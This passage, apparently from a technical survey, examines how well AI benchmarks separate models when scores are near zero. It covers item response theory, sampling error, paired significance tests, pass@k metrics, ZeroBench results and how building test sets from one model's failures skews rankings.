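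The scale has no natural zero or unit. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They set the average ability of their models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. An ability of 0.5 on such a scale means a model is somewhat better than the average model in the sample, but doesn't by itself show what the model can do.

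Researchers usually estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, by finding the values that best explain a table of right and wrong answers. Items that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, add little to these estimates. If every model misses an item, its difficulty could lie anywhere above the strongest model's ability. Its discrimination can't be determined either, as Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) noted in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*. Land and Bikel dropped 8 percent of their roughly 21,000 items because every text-generating model in the sample had given the same answer.

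The slope of the curve is how fast the chance of a right answer, P, rises with ability. It equals aP(1 − P) and is steepest, at a/4, where the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The benchmark's sensitivity is the average slope over all its items, which is how much the expected score changes for a small change in ability.

Vania and colleagues used the slope at their best model's ability to judge which of 29 language datasets could still measure progress. They fitted the curves to the answers of 18 models, each at five stages of training. SNLI had little room left to measure further progress. HellaSwag, a test of common sense built by adversarial filtering, was among the three datasets with the most steeply sloped items. ANLI had many hard items too but wasn't among the three, so items that were hard for models didn't necessarily have steep slopes.

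Sensitivity leaves out random error, which is also largest when a model has an even chance. Item information takes both into account. It is the square of the slope divided by the variance of a single answer, P(1 − P):

(aP(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P).

Test information is the sum of the information from each item. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it as a measure of how precisely a benchmark estimates ability at each point on the scale. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the test information.

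P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an item that a model passes half the time and 0.0475 for an item that it passes 5 percent of the time. If the two kinds of item have the same discrimination, a benchmark therefore needs 0.25/0.0475, or about 5.3, times as many of the hard items to separate the same two abilities equally well.

If a second model is slightly better and passes 55 percent of the medium items where the first passes 50, the same difference in ability raises the pass rate on the hard items only from 5 percent to 6. The gap is about a fifth as large, but the standard error of a score on 100 items falls only from 5 points to 2.2, so the gap is about 2.3 times smaller relative to the error. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of items, separating the models equally well takes 2.3², or 5.3, times as many hard items.

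| Pass rate (%) | P(1 − P) | Items needed to match 100 items passed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 2,525 |
| 5 | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 156 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80 | 0.16 | 156 |
| 95 | 0.0475 | 526 |

The table is symmetrical around 50 percent. If the leading models pass every item on a general test 95 percent of the time, replacing it with an equally long failure set that they pass 5 percent of the time does not separate them any better. The replacement helps only if it brings pass rates closer to 50 percent.

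Guessing makes hard items worse still. If a model that doesn't know the answer has a chance c of guessing it, the information becomes

a² × ((1 − P)/P) × ((P − c)/(1 − c))².

With five options, c is 0.2. A model that can work out 5 percent of the answers and guesses the rest scores 24 percent, and each item gives about 0.008a² of information. A model that can work out 95 percent scores 96 percent, and each item gives about 0.038a². A nearly impossible multiple-choice test is therefore much less informative than a nearly solved one.

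### The same items as models improve

A Wright map is a diagram that places models and items on one scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends it for checking whether items suit the group taking the test. On a map of a new failure set, most items would lie above all the models. The items become informative as newer models reach their level and stop being informative once models have passed it.

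Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build this into an economic model. They assume that an item discriminates best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models, and less once developers have trained on it or tuned their systems to it. They also assume that the cost of writing an item rises ever faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. Under these assumptions, keeping a benchmark useful costs more as models improve. They do not measure these relationships.

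HLE's history fits the first part. If all 2,500 of its questions discriminate equally well and guessing plays no role, then at GPT-4o's pass rate of 2.7 percent the whole exam could give no more information than about 260 questions that the model passes half the time. The limit rises to about 1,890 such questions at GPT-5's 25.3 percent, and to about 2,420 at the 59.0 percent that Claude Mythos 5 scored without tools. By this measure, the exam could have been far more informative in 2026 than when it came out.

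These figures are upper limits. A model could also score 59 percent by always solving 59 percent of the questions and never solving the rest, in which case none of the questions would measure its ability precisely. A middling score is useful only if the individual questions are moderately difficult for that model.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out how a benchmark's mix of difficulties affects a comparison between models. The gap between two models on a benchmark is the average of their gaps at each item's difficulty. If the models differ only on hard questions, they look nearly tied on a mostly easy benchmark and far apart on a failure set. Both results are valid, but for different mixes of work.

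They also prove a limit on how misleading the comparison can be. Let W be the average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target mix of items. If the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target mix by at most L × W. When the gap on the target mix is larger than L × W, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly. A failure set is far from an ordinary mix of questions on this scale, so W is large and the guarantee is weak for ordinary use.

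Gaps in a benchmark's difficulty scale, where it has no items, are another problem. Sun and colleagues show that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, repeating the test may never reveal the improvement. They estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and found large gaps in many. Adding three items to each benchmark, rewritten from existing questions, reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21 to 39 percent.

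People who build a benchmark from models' failures deliberately leave out easy questions. This does no harm when they compare only strong models, but it hides differences between weak ones. OpenAI partly filled this gap in SimpleQA by letting GPT-3.5 help select the questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam on an ability scale

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026), by three Stanford students, estimates where HLE measures well. The students tested 37 models on HLE's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and kept the 29 models that gave usable answers to at least 95 percent of them.

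All 29 models missed the same 85 questions, so those questions did not separate any of them. Sharma and colleagues fitted the two-parameter curve to the other 428 and found a median discrimination of 1.49. At that value, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has an 82 percent chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has an 18 percent chance, so many of the questions separated models well.

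The items separated mainly models of moderate ability. The test information peaked at an ability of −0.35, close to where most of the models were, and fell sharply above 0. Only the two or three strongest models, led by Claude Opus 4.7, had abilities above 0. The benchmark therefore appeared to measure the leading models less precisely than the models behind them, even though it was built to be hard for the leading ones.

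Engineering questions had the highest median difficulty but the lowest median discrimination, 0.77, while questions in computer science and AI were among the easiest and had the highest median discrimination, 2.63. Information grows with the square of the discrimination parameter, so a typical computer science question gives almost 12 times as much information at its best point as a typical engineering question. Engineering questions gave 69 percent of their information above 0, where the strongest models were, but only 18 of the 428 questions were in engineering.

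The estimates rest on few models. The fit estimates 885 values, two for each of 428 questions and one for each of 29 models, from only 29 answers per question. When a question perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, its best-fitting discrimination grows without limit. Between 14 and 26 percent of the questions passed a value of 5, depending on the calculation's random starting values, and Sharma and colleagues capped these at 5. A question at the cap still contributes as much information as 11 questions at the median, so the information curve depends heavily on the questions whose discrimination is least certain.

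The position of the peak also changed with the starting values, so −0.35 isn't a precise result. The fit gave GPT-4o an oddly low ability with a wide margin of error. Sharma and colleagues report that the broader patterns stayed the same, including which models ranked highest and which subjects were most informative about strong models.

Part of the curve's fall above 0 comes from leaving out the 85 questions that no model solved. If their reference answers are right, those questions are too hard for the models in the sample but could separate stronger ones later. The curve shows how well the exam measured these 29 models, and may understate how well it will measure later models.

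The questions were also all multiple-choice. They make up about a fifth of the exam and passed a looser screening than the exact-answer questions. The two-parameter curve doesn't account for guessing. The exact-answer questions might measure the strongest models better or worse than these did.

### Choosing items to suit each model

If the value of an item depends on the model, no fixed list of items is best for every model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead choose the items during the test, as some computerized exams for people do. They first fitted two-parameter curves to the answers of 102 models on six existing benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. To test a new model, they then proceed as follows:

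1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Calculate how much information each unused item would give at that ability, and ask the one that would give the most.
3. Repeat until the model has answered a set number of items, and report the estimated ability instead of the pass rate.

A right answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on six models, using 61 to 94 training snapshots of each. They compared it with two baselines that used random items, one scored by pass rate and the other by estimated ability. The table shows two kinds of error. Rank error is the distance between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank on another benchmark for the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score varies from one snapshot to the next.

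| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, pass rate | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Chosen items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, scoring by ability produced nearly all of the small improvement in rank error, and choosing the items produced all of the improvement in fluctuation. With 10 items, each change improved both measures.

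The method also did better than keeping only hard items. A fixed, harder version of MMLU with 1,848 items had a rank error of 14.5 and a fluctuation of 20.4, compared with 8.3 and 4.8 for the same number of items chosen to suit each model. Many of the snapshots came from early in training, when the models were weak, so a hard test suited them badly. The gap might be smaller if only leading models were tested.

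An old test can also hold more information than its pass rates show. During the last 30 percent of OLMo2-7B's training, its pass rate on random HellaSwag items did not clearly improve, but its estimated ability on chosen items kept rising. In such cases, researchers may be able to separate models again by choosing and weighting existing items, without collecting new failures.

Choosing items carefully can't make a failure set separate models if the set is too hard for all of them. Hofmann and colleagues explain that if none of the models used to fit the curves solved an item, the fit gives it the same maximum difficulty as every other unsolved item. A stronger new model soon reaches those items, and the method has no estimate of which are harder. Getting one requires collecting answers from stronger models and fitting the curves again. A new failure set may consist almost entirely of such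 items.

### Whether one scale fits all models

All of this assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Two models with the same overall ability may have different strengths, so an item can be easy for one and hard for the other. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an ability estimate doesn't automatically carry over from one group of test takers to another. It carries over only if the items behave the same way in both groups.

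Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether stronger models do better on each item. For each of three groups of six models, they ranked the models by overall benchmark score, collected 20 answers per item from each model, and flagged items on which stronger models had lower pass rates than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they flagged between 48 and 58 percent of the items, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 percent or fewer.

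Some of those items may have faulty answers, but the number flagged also depends on the models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues flagged 4 percent of items using models from the Qwen2.5 family and 28 percent using models from several families. The questions and reference answers were the same both times, so faulty answers can't explain the difference. A problem that is hard for one model seems more likely to be hard for another if both come from the same family.

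Evidence from whole benchmarks supports the single scale more strongly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For pairs of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways, first assuming that each model has one ability across both benchmarks, then assuming that it has a separate ability for each. They scored each set of predictions by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one.

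Separate abilities raised that chance by only about 0.01, both for pairs of benchmarks that tested the same kind of capability and for pairs in which one tested knowledge and the other reasoning. The gain was about 0.03 for pairs that tested the same aspect of safety. The largest gain, about 0.06, was for pairs in which one benchmark rewarded models for refusing harmful requests and the other for not refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other, which a single ability cannot describe.

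Evidence from HLE is mixed. Sharma and colleagues first reported that one general ability accounted for 99.8 percent of the variation that the questions had in common. The revised version of their paper drops that figure and compares the results with simulated models that differ in only one ability. Questions from the same subject clustered no more than they did in the simulations. But the typical correlation between the models' rankings in two subjects was 0.43, against an average of 0.68 in the simulations, so the order of the models changed more from subject to subject than it would if they differed in only one ability.

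One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which ability is a list of numbers and each item has its own weights for them. A question about the physics of bridges might depend mostly on one ability and a question about Latin grammar on another. But the extra numbers require more data, and Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from versions like this than from fitting one ability per benchmark.

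Whether a benchmark uses a single scale affects which items its builder should keep. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that an item whose results bear little relation to the total score may be sound and test a different ability from the rest, even though it looks useless on a single scale. A builder who keeps only the items with the highest discrimination may remove the few that measure a second skill, and the remaining items will then seem to show that there is only one.

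Failure sets particularly challenge the assumption that a single scale can describe models' ability. If one ability governed every answer, two equally able models would have the same expected score on any set of items, even if the makers had selected the items against one of them (the adversary model), provided that both models answered the items afresh. If the adversary model still does worse, the two models must differ in some way that the scale leaves out.

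## How far apart scores must be when all of them are low

One of two equally able models can also score lower by chance. Before attributing a gap between two low scores to a difference in ability or to selection, readers need to know how large a gap chance alone produces.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger population of items that its makers could have used. Another draw would give a somewhat different pass rate. The standard error measures how much pass rates vary from draw to draw. For a pass rate p on n independent items it is

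√(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95 percent of the time, a score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the rate the model would reach on the whole population.

This rule is unreliable near zero. If a model passes 1 of 30 items, it scores 3.3 percent, and the rule puts its true rate between −3.1 and 9.8 percent, though a pass rate can't be negative. If a model passes none, its estimated standard error is zero, as if the score were exact. The Wilson interval, which *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses for a test of coding agents, avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising.

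| Items | Standard error at a score of 10% (points) | Wilson interval at a score of 10% | Highest true rate compatible with a score of zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 | 3.5–25.6 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.5–17.4 | 3.0 |
| 2,500 | 0.6 | 8.9–11.2 | 0.1 |

The last column gives the true success rate at which a model would still score zero one time in 20. A model with a 3 percent chance of getting each of 100 items right misses all of them with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A score of zero out of 100 is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

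Error bars treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a larger population. For a failure set, that population contains only items that would have passed the same screening, so error bars help show whether one model is better than another on such items, but they don't help explain what a low score means.

Sampling error is not the only reason to distrust a small gap. On HLE's 2,500 questions, the 1.4-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 2.7 times its standard error, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The builders' warning about small changes in scores near zero therefore has to rest on other causes, such as guessing and the screening of questions.

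The formula also assumes that items are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage or image. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

On short tests, the intervals can overlap across a large part of a leaderboard. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists seven coding agents with pass rates from 7.3 to 17.3 percent. The interval for the lowest rate is 1.3 to 14.7 percent, and the interval for the highest is 6.7 to 28.7 percent. All seven intervals include every rate from 6.7 to 13.3 percent, so the agents could all have the same true rate.

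### Comparing models item by item

Suppose model A solves 12 of 100 items and model B solves 5. A test that uses only the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.13. The p-value is the chance that two equally good models would differ by at least this much, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

A and B took the same 100 items, though, so we need to count only the items that one model solved and the other didn't. If the models are equally good, A is as likely as B to have solved each of these items, as in a fair coin toss. The exact paired test calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these items did.

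| Solved by both | Solved by A only | Solved by B only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 12 | 5 | 0.14 |

If the models share four solved items, nine items remain that only one of them solved. Of the 512 ways nine coins can fall, 20 split 8 to 1 or more unevenly, a probability of 0.039. If the models share no solved items, the same two scores give a probability of 0.14. A leaderboard that prints only "12 percent" and "5 percent" doesn't show how many solved items the models share, so readers can't tell which probability applies.

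The same reasoning appears in Miller's formula for the standard error of a difference,

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. The more the models agree about which items are easy, the smaller the error. In the example, four shared items reduce it from 3.9 points to 2.9. Miller expects even unrelated models to agree to some extent and calls the reduction free. He recommends that developers publish paired differences and correlations along with the scores.

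If B solves nothing, only A's successes count in the paired test. Five successes give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so A must solve at least six items for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level, whatever the length of the benchmark. Six items are 20 percent of a 30-item test, 6 percent of a 100-item test and 0.24 percent of a 2,500-item test.

Barely reaching that minimum is a matter of luck, so anyone planning a benchmark needs a margin. To detect a true gap of δ four times out of five, Miller's formula requires about

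7.85 × V/δ²

items, where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on an item. For a gap of 3 points his worked example gives 969, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 items. His V of 1/9 suits a benchmark with middling scores. It is smaller when both models fail most items: for pass rates of 5 and 8 percent, with 3 percent of the items solved by both, V is about 0.07 and some 600 items are enough. With only 100 items, and the same overlap, the better model would have to pass about 15 percent to the other's 5.

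All this applies to two models picked in advance. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ in a test at the 0.05 level. The Holm correction guards against this by comparing the strongest result's p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, then relaxing the threshold step by step for the rest.

*BOBA* tested ten models on 280 items. A paired comparison separated 26 of the 45 pairs of models, while an unpaired test separated 20. After a Holm correction, 17 of the 26 remained separated, and the leader was no longer separated from the runner-up.

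High scores are also hard to separate. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on about 136 questions about Australian clinical policy. Among the models available through their developers' APIs, the top five scored from 82.2 to 92.7 percent, and no two of them differed significantly. An unpaired test of the highest and lowest of those five would give a p-value of about 0.01, which might suffice if that were the only comparison but is far too high when comparing all 378 pairs of models. In *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), Khosravi and Huo applied a stricter test, which stays valid however often people check the leaderboard, to five frontier benchmarks. When they compared all pairs at once, they could not certify which of the top two models was better on any of the five.

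### Noise from one run to the next

A model that answers partly at random can also get a different score on the same items. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

(Var(x) + E[σ²])/n.

Here x is the model's average result on an item over many attempts, and σ² is the variance of a single attempt around that average. Adding items reduces both parts. Asking each item K times and averaging the results divides only the second part by K.

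If the model's chances of success on the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance from sampling its answers is twice the variance from the choice of items. Two attempts per item then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. In another of Miller's examples, a benchmark of 198 items can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points with one attempt per item and 7.5 points with ten.

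How much repetition helps when a score is very low depends on why it is low. The table compares two imaginary models with the same average score on 100 items.

| | Always solves 10 items, never the other 90 | Has a 10% chance on every item |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 10 | 10 |
| Typical variation between runs (points) | 0 | 3 |
| pass@5 (%) | 10 | 41 |
| pass^5 (%) | 10 | 0.001 |

The last two rows use measures that many hard benchmarks now report. Pass@k is the share of items that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. For an item that a model has a chance p of solving, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Repeating the test doesn't change the first model's scores, since every run gives the same result, but it shows that the second model can't be relied on to solve any item.

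The second model would rank far ahead on pass@5 and far behind on pass^5. Neither ranking is wrong, but pass@5 is the better measure for a user who can check answers and keep the good one, and pass^5 for a user who can't. Pass@k also rewards guessing, because a model that varies its guesses has k chances to hit the answer.

In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), the gap between models depended on how successes were counted. Models attempted 161 tasks on scientific images three times each. They solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, and differed mainly in how often all three attempts succeeded. Gemini 4 Carbon led by the stricter count with 103 tasks, two more than GPT-6 Astra. That lead is no evidence that Carbon is the better model. Even if Carbon succeeded on every task that Astra did, plus two more, the 2-to-0 split would give a p-value of 0.5.

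Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable next word, removes the randomness, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behavior and can bias the score. On hard items, this can make the score too low. If a model has a 30 percent chance of giving the right answer and a 50 percent chance of giving one particular wrong answer, then at a temperature of zero it will probably give the wrong one every time.

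### ZeroBench

ZeroBench is a set of 100 questions about images, which its makers designed to be impossible for the leading models of early 2025. People wrote the questions, and the makers reviewed them and filtered them for difficulty. One question shows a menu from an awkward angle and asks how much it would cost, in Hong Kong dollars, to order one of everything. Another shows a collection of weights and asks for the sum of two counts and two total weights. Misreading one number in either image would make the answer wrong.

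The makers tested 20 models at a temperature of zero, and every one scored 0 percent on the main questions, so those questions separated none of the 190 pairs. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, had the same score as o1 pro, and each could have had a true accuracy of up to 3 percent.

For all models but o1 pro, the makers also reported pass@5, from five attempts at a temperature of 0.7. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking solved seven questions at least once, and no other model solved more than three. None of them solved any question all five times. Four models solved nothing, and the gap between them and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking is the widest among the 171 pairs of models. A paired test between Gemini and one of these four gives a p-value of 0.016, which would not be significant after a Holm correction for all 171 pairs.

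In case models scored near zero on the main questions, the makers had also broken them into 334 easier sub-questions, such as how many items are on the menu and what the first one costs. Models' scores on the sub-questions ranged from 3.4 percent for Reka Edge to 24.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. A simple unpaired test on the published counts separates a little under half of the 190 pairs of models, but no pair within the top ten. The test treats the sub-questions as independent, but several of them usually concern the same image, so the real number of separated pairs may be lower.

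The models also ranked differently on the sub-questions. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, which led on pass@5, came eighth. Reka Edge came last by a wide margin. It answered 12 sub-questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 71, although each had solved exactly one main question in five attempts.

Such differences could barely show in scores on the main questions. Suppose a question has three independent steps. A model with a 24 percent chance on each step solves the whole question 1.4 percent of the time, and a model with a 12 percent chance solves it 0.2 percent of the time. The first model is twice as likely to get each step right, but the expected scores differ by only 1.2 points, which is far too little to detect with 100 items.

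A later conference paper, also called *ZeroBench*, followed 26 newer models over the next year, and some scored above zero. The best results were 6 percent on pass^5 (questions solved in all five attempts) and 19 percent on pass@5 (questions solved in at least one of five). The 6 percent is six questions, which happens to be the fewest that can separate a model from one that solves none.

By summer 2026, scores had risen again. The model card *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives pass@5 for five models, with and without Python.

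| Model | pass@5 without Python (%) | pass@5 with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 34 |

The benchmark, on which every model once scored zero, now clearly separates these five models from those of early 2025, none of which scored above 7 percent on pass@5. It still can't rank the five against each other. The widest gap, 12 points between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with Python, has a p-value of about 0.08 in an unpaired test. A paired test might be more sensitive, but it needs the results for each question. Python added 17 to 23 points to each score, more than the gap between any two models in the same column.

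Companies tend to publish the more generous measure. Meta's *muse spark eval methodology* lists pass@5 as its primary metric for ZeroBench, following the benchmark's leaderboard. Meta also uses another language model to judge whether an answer is right, while the sample code on ZeroBench's site requires the final answer to match the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization. A gap of a few points between two companies' reports could therefore come from differences in grading.

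### Measures of separation

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, propose one of several measures of how well a benchmark separates models. Their measure, separability, is the share of model pairs whose 95 percent intervals don't overlap. This standard is stricter than an ordinary unpaired test. If two scores have equal standard errors, the gap between them must exceed 3.9 standard errors for their intervals not to overlap, but only 2.8 to pass the test.

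Li and colleagues used the measure to assess Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 requests that people had typed into a public chatbot site. GPT-4 Turbo selected the requests by rating qualities such as specificity, complexity and required knowledge. The benchmark is therefore meant to be demanding, but it wasn't built from models' failures. Its separability across 20 models was 87.4 percent, compared with 22.6 percent for MT-Bench, an older benchmark.

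But MT-Bench has only 160 prompts, and going from 160 to 500 narrows the intervals by a factor of about 1.8 even if the prompts are no better. A second experiment by Li and colleagues is more convincing because it holds the length fixed. They drew 250 prompts from another collection of conversations with the same selection method and 250 at random. The selected prompts separated 86.7 percent of pairs of models, and the random ones separated 75.6 percent. The correlation with a ranking based on people's preferences was 91.5 percent for the selected prompts and 45.5 percent for the random ones. Selecting the prompts helped, but far less than the comparison with MT-Bench suggests.

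*The Mighty ToRR* (2025) measured separability on questions about tables. It was 38 percent on one dataset, over 71 percent on another, and 79 percent on all the datasets pooled together. The paper cites this as support for testing on varied data, but the pooled set also has more items, which alone would narrow the intervals.

The share of model pairs that a benchmark separates also depends on which models are compared. Adding a very weak model creates many easy pairs and raises the share. *BOBA* therefore avoids comparing raw counts across leaderboards of different sizes and instead looks at neighbors in the ranking and pairs among the top five. Its benchmark separated three of nine neighboring pairs and seven of the ten pairs among the top five.

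Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose a Discriminability Score that needs no intervals:

(s/m) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart),

where s is the standard deviation of the models' scores and m is their mean. They regard a value above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as minimal. Scores of 2, 5 and 8 percent have a standard deviation of 3 and a mean of 5, and every pair is more than 2 points apart, so they get 0.60. Scores of 52, 55 and 58 percent have the same standard deviation and get about 0.05.

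The published results show how dividing by the mean raises the measure when scores are low. Across 11 models, scores on the science test ARC ran from 56 to 95 percent, a range of 39 points, and the measure was 0.11. Scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, ran from 11 to 32 percent, a range of only 21 points, but the measure was 0.31.

There are two reasons to give gaps between low scores more weight. On the ability scale of item response theory, with a discrimination of 1, moving from 2 to 8 percent takes six times as large an increase in ability as moving from 52 to 58 percent. Low scores also have smaller standard errors. On 100 items, the gap between 2 and 8 percent is about 2.0 standard errors, while the gap between 52 and 58 percent is about 0.9. Gaps between low scores therefore deserve a higher rating, but the Discriminability Score makes the difference elevenfold.

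The larger problem is that both of these reasons apply equally near 100 percent, where the separation score does the opposite. Models that score 92, 95 and 98 percent get a separation score of 0.03, but the same results reported as error rates of 8, 5 and 2 percent get 0.60. Item information is the same at both ends of the scale, and a measure of separation shouldn't depend on whether researchers count right answers or wrong ones.

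The formula also doesn't account for the number of items. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, has one of the highest scores, 0.74. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so any two models that differ by a single problem count as meaningfully different. The results are even more misleading near the floor. If three models solve 0, 0 and 3 of 100 items, the benchmark gets 1.41, although a paired test can't separate any of them. If all three score zero, as every model did on ZeroBench's main questions, the formula divides zero by zero. Dividing by the mean is a flaw in a measure meant to show whether a benchmark separates models, and it inflates the results for failure sets in particular.

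Other measures leave out the mean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* bases one on the Gini mean difference, the average gap between two models' scores, which is 4 points for both sets of three scores above. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) use the share of model pairs whose scores are more than 1 point apart. Noise can also produce such gaps, so they combine this share with a measure of stability. They regenerate the whole benchmark from scratch and check whether the models rank in the same order. This shows directly how results vary with new items, which a standard error can only estimate, but it requires a process that can produce those items on demand.

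Qian and colleagues used a measure that favors low scores, yet the hardest items still did poorly on it. Keeping only the items that most models failed lowered the Discriminability Score from 0.34 to 0.26, while keeping only items of medium difficulty raised it to 0.47. The hard items also changed the order of the models more, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 means the same order as the full benchmark, compared with 0.93 for the medium items.

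## Whether selecting against particular models changes the ranking

Chance can change the order of models with similar scores. Selecting questions against particular models can also change the order, even if each model answers each question the same way every time and the benchmark is very long.

Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of the 1,000 items in a pool and share 120 of those failures. Both score 80 percent on the whole pool. On the 200 items that A failed, A scores zero and B scores 40 percent, because B passes 80 of them. On the 200 items that B failed, the scores are reversed. A third model, C, is weaker and fails 300 items, including 130 of the 200 that A failed. C passes the other 70, so it scores 35 percent on A's failures, where A scores zero.

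This extra loss of score on a set selected against a model is called the adversary penalty. It also lowers the scores of models with similar weaknesses. A model closely related to A that failed 180 of the same 200 items would score 10 percent on A's failures, well below C, even if it scored the same as A on the whole pool.

The rule for combining several adversary models also matters. Suppose C also fails 130 of the items that B fails, including 100 of the 120 that A and B both fail.

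| Items in the benchmark | Number of items | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Failed by A | 200 | 0 | 40 | 35 |
| Failed by B | 200 | 40 | 0 | 35 |
| Failed by A or B or both | 280 | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| Failed by both A and B | 120 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Failed by at least one of the three | 420 | 52 | 52 | 29 |

Keeping every item that A or B failed is fair between those two, because it drops only items that both of them pass. But C fails 140 of the 720 dropped items, and without them it ranks first. C returns to third place only when the selection also keeps the items it failed. SimpleQA required at least one of four OpenAI models to be wrong, which resembles the fourth row. For exact-answer questions, HLE required every screening model to be wrong, which resembles the fifth.

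The size of the penalty follows from the formulas for a model's score on its own failures and on another model's. If two models have the same score m on the pool, the adversary model is expected to score lower than the other on the items it missed once, by

(Var(p) − Cov(p, q)) / (1 − m),

where p and q are the two models' chances of answering an item correctly. For A and B, the variance is 0.16 and the covariance 0.08, which gives 0.08/0.2, or 40 points. The penalty disappears if both models find the same items hard to the same degree. It also shrinks if the adversary model fails partly at random. If luck halved both the variance and the covariance, the penalty would be 20 points.

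### Eighteen models as adversaries

In 2021, Phang and colleagues measured the effect by filtering the same test sets with a different adversary model each time. Their 18 models, which included several versions of BERT and RoBERTa, had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters and needed training on each task. Because these results come from older models, the penalty may be larger or smaller in today's chatbots, but few experiments since have varied the adversary so systematically.

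Phang and colleagues used four datasets that had not been built against a model: MNLI and SNLI, which contain sentence pairs, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which contain multiple-choice questions about common sense. They filtered each dataset with AFLite, which removes items whose answers simple classifiers can predict from a model's embeddings, using each of the 18 models in turn as the adversary. Then they scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

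The tested model was trained on the full training set, while the separate copy that supplied the adversary's embeddings was trained on a tenth of it, or on 5,000 examples for the common-sense datasets. Any penalty therefore had to carry over from one trained copy of a base model to another. The results are averages over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger adversaries produced harder test sets. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MNLI set. None scored above 45 percent on the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of the DeBERTa model. Guessing among the three labels would give 33 percent. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect that these two datasets were harder for the models to begin with, so the adversaries had fewer easy items to remove.

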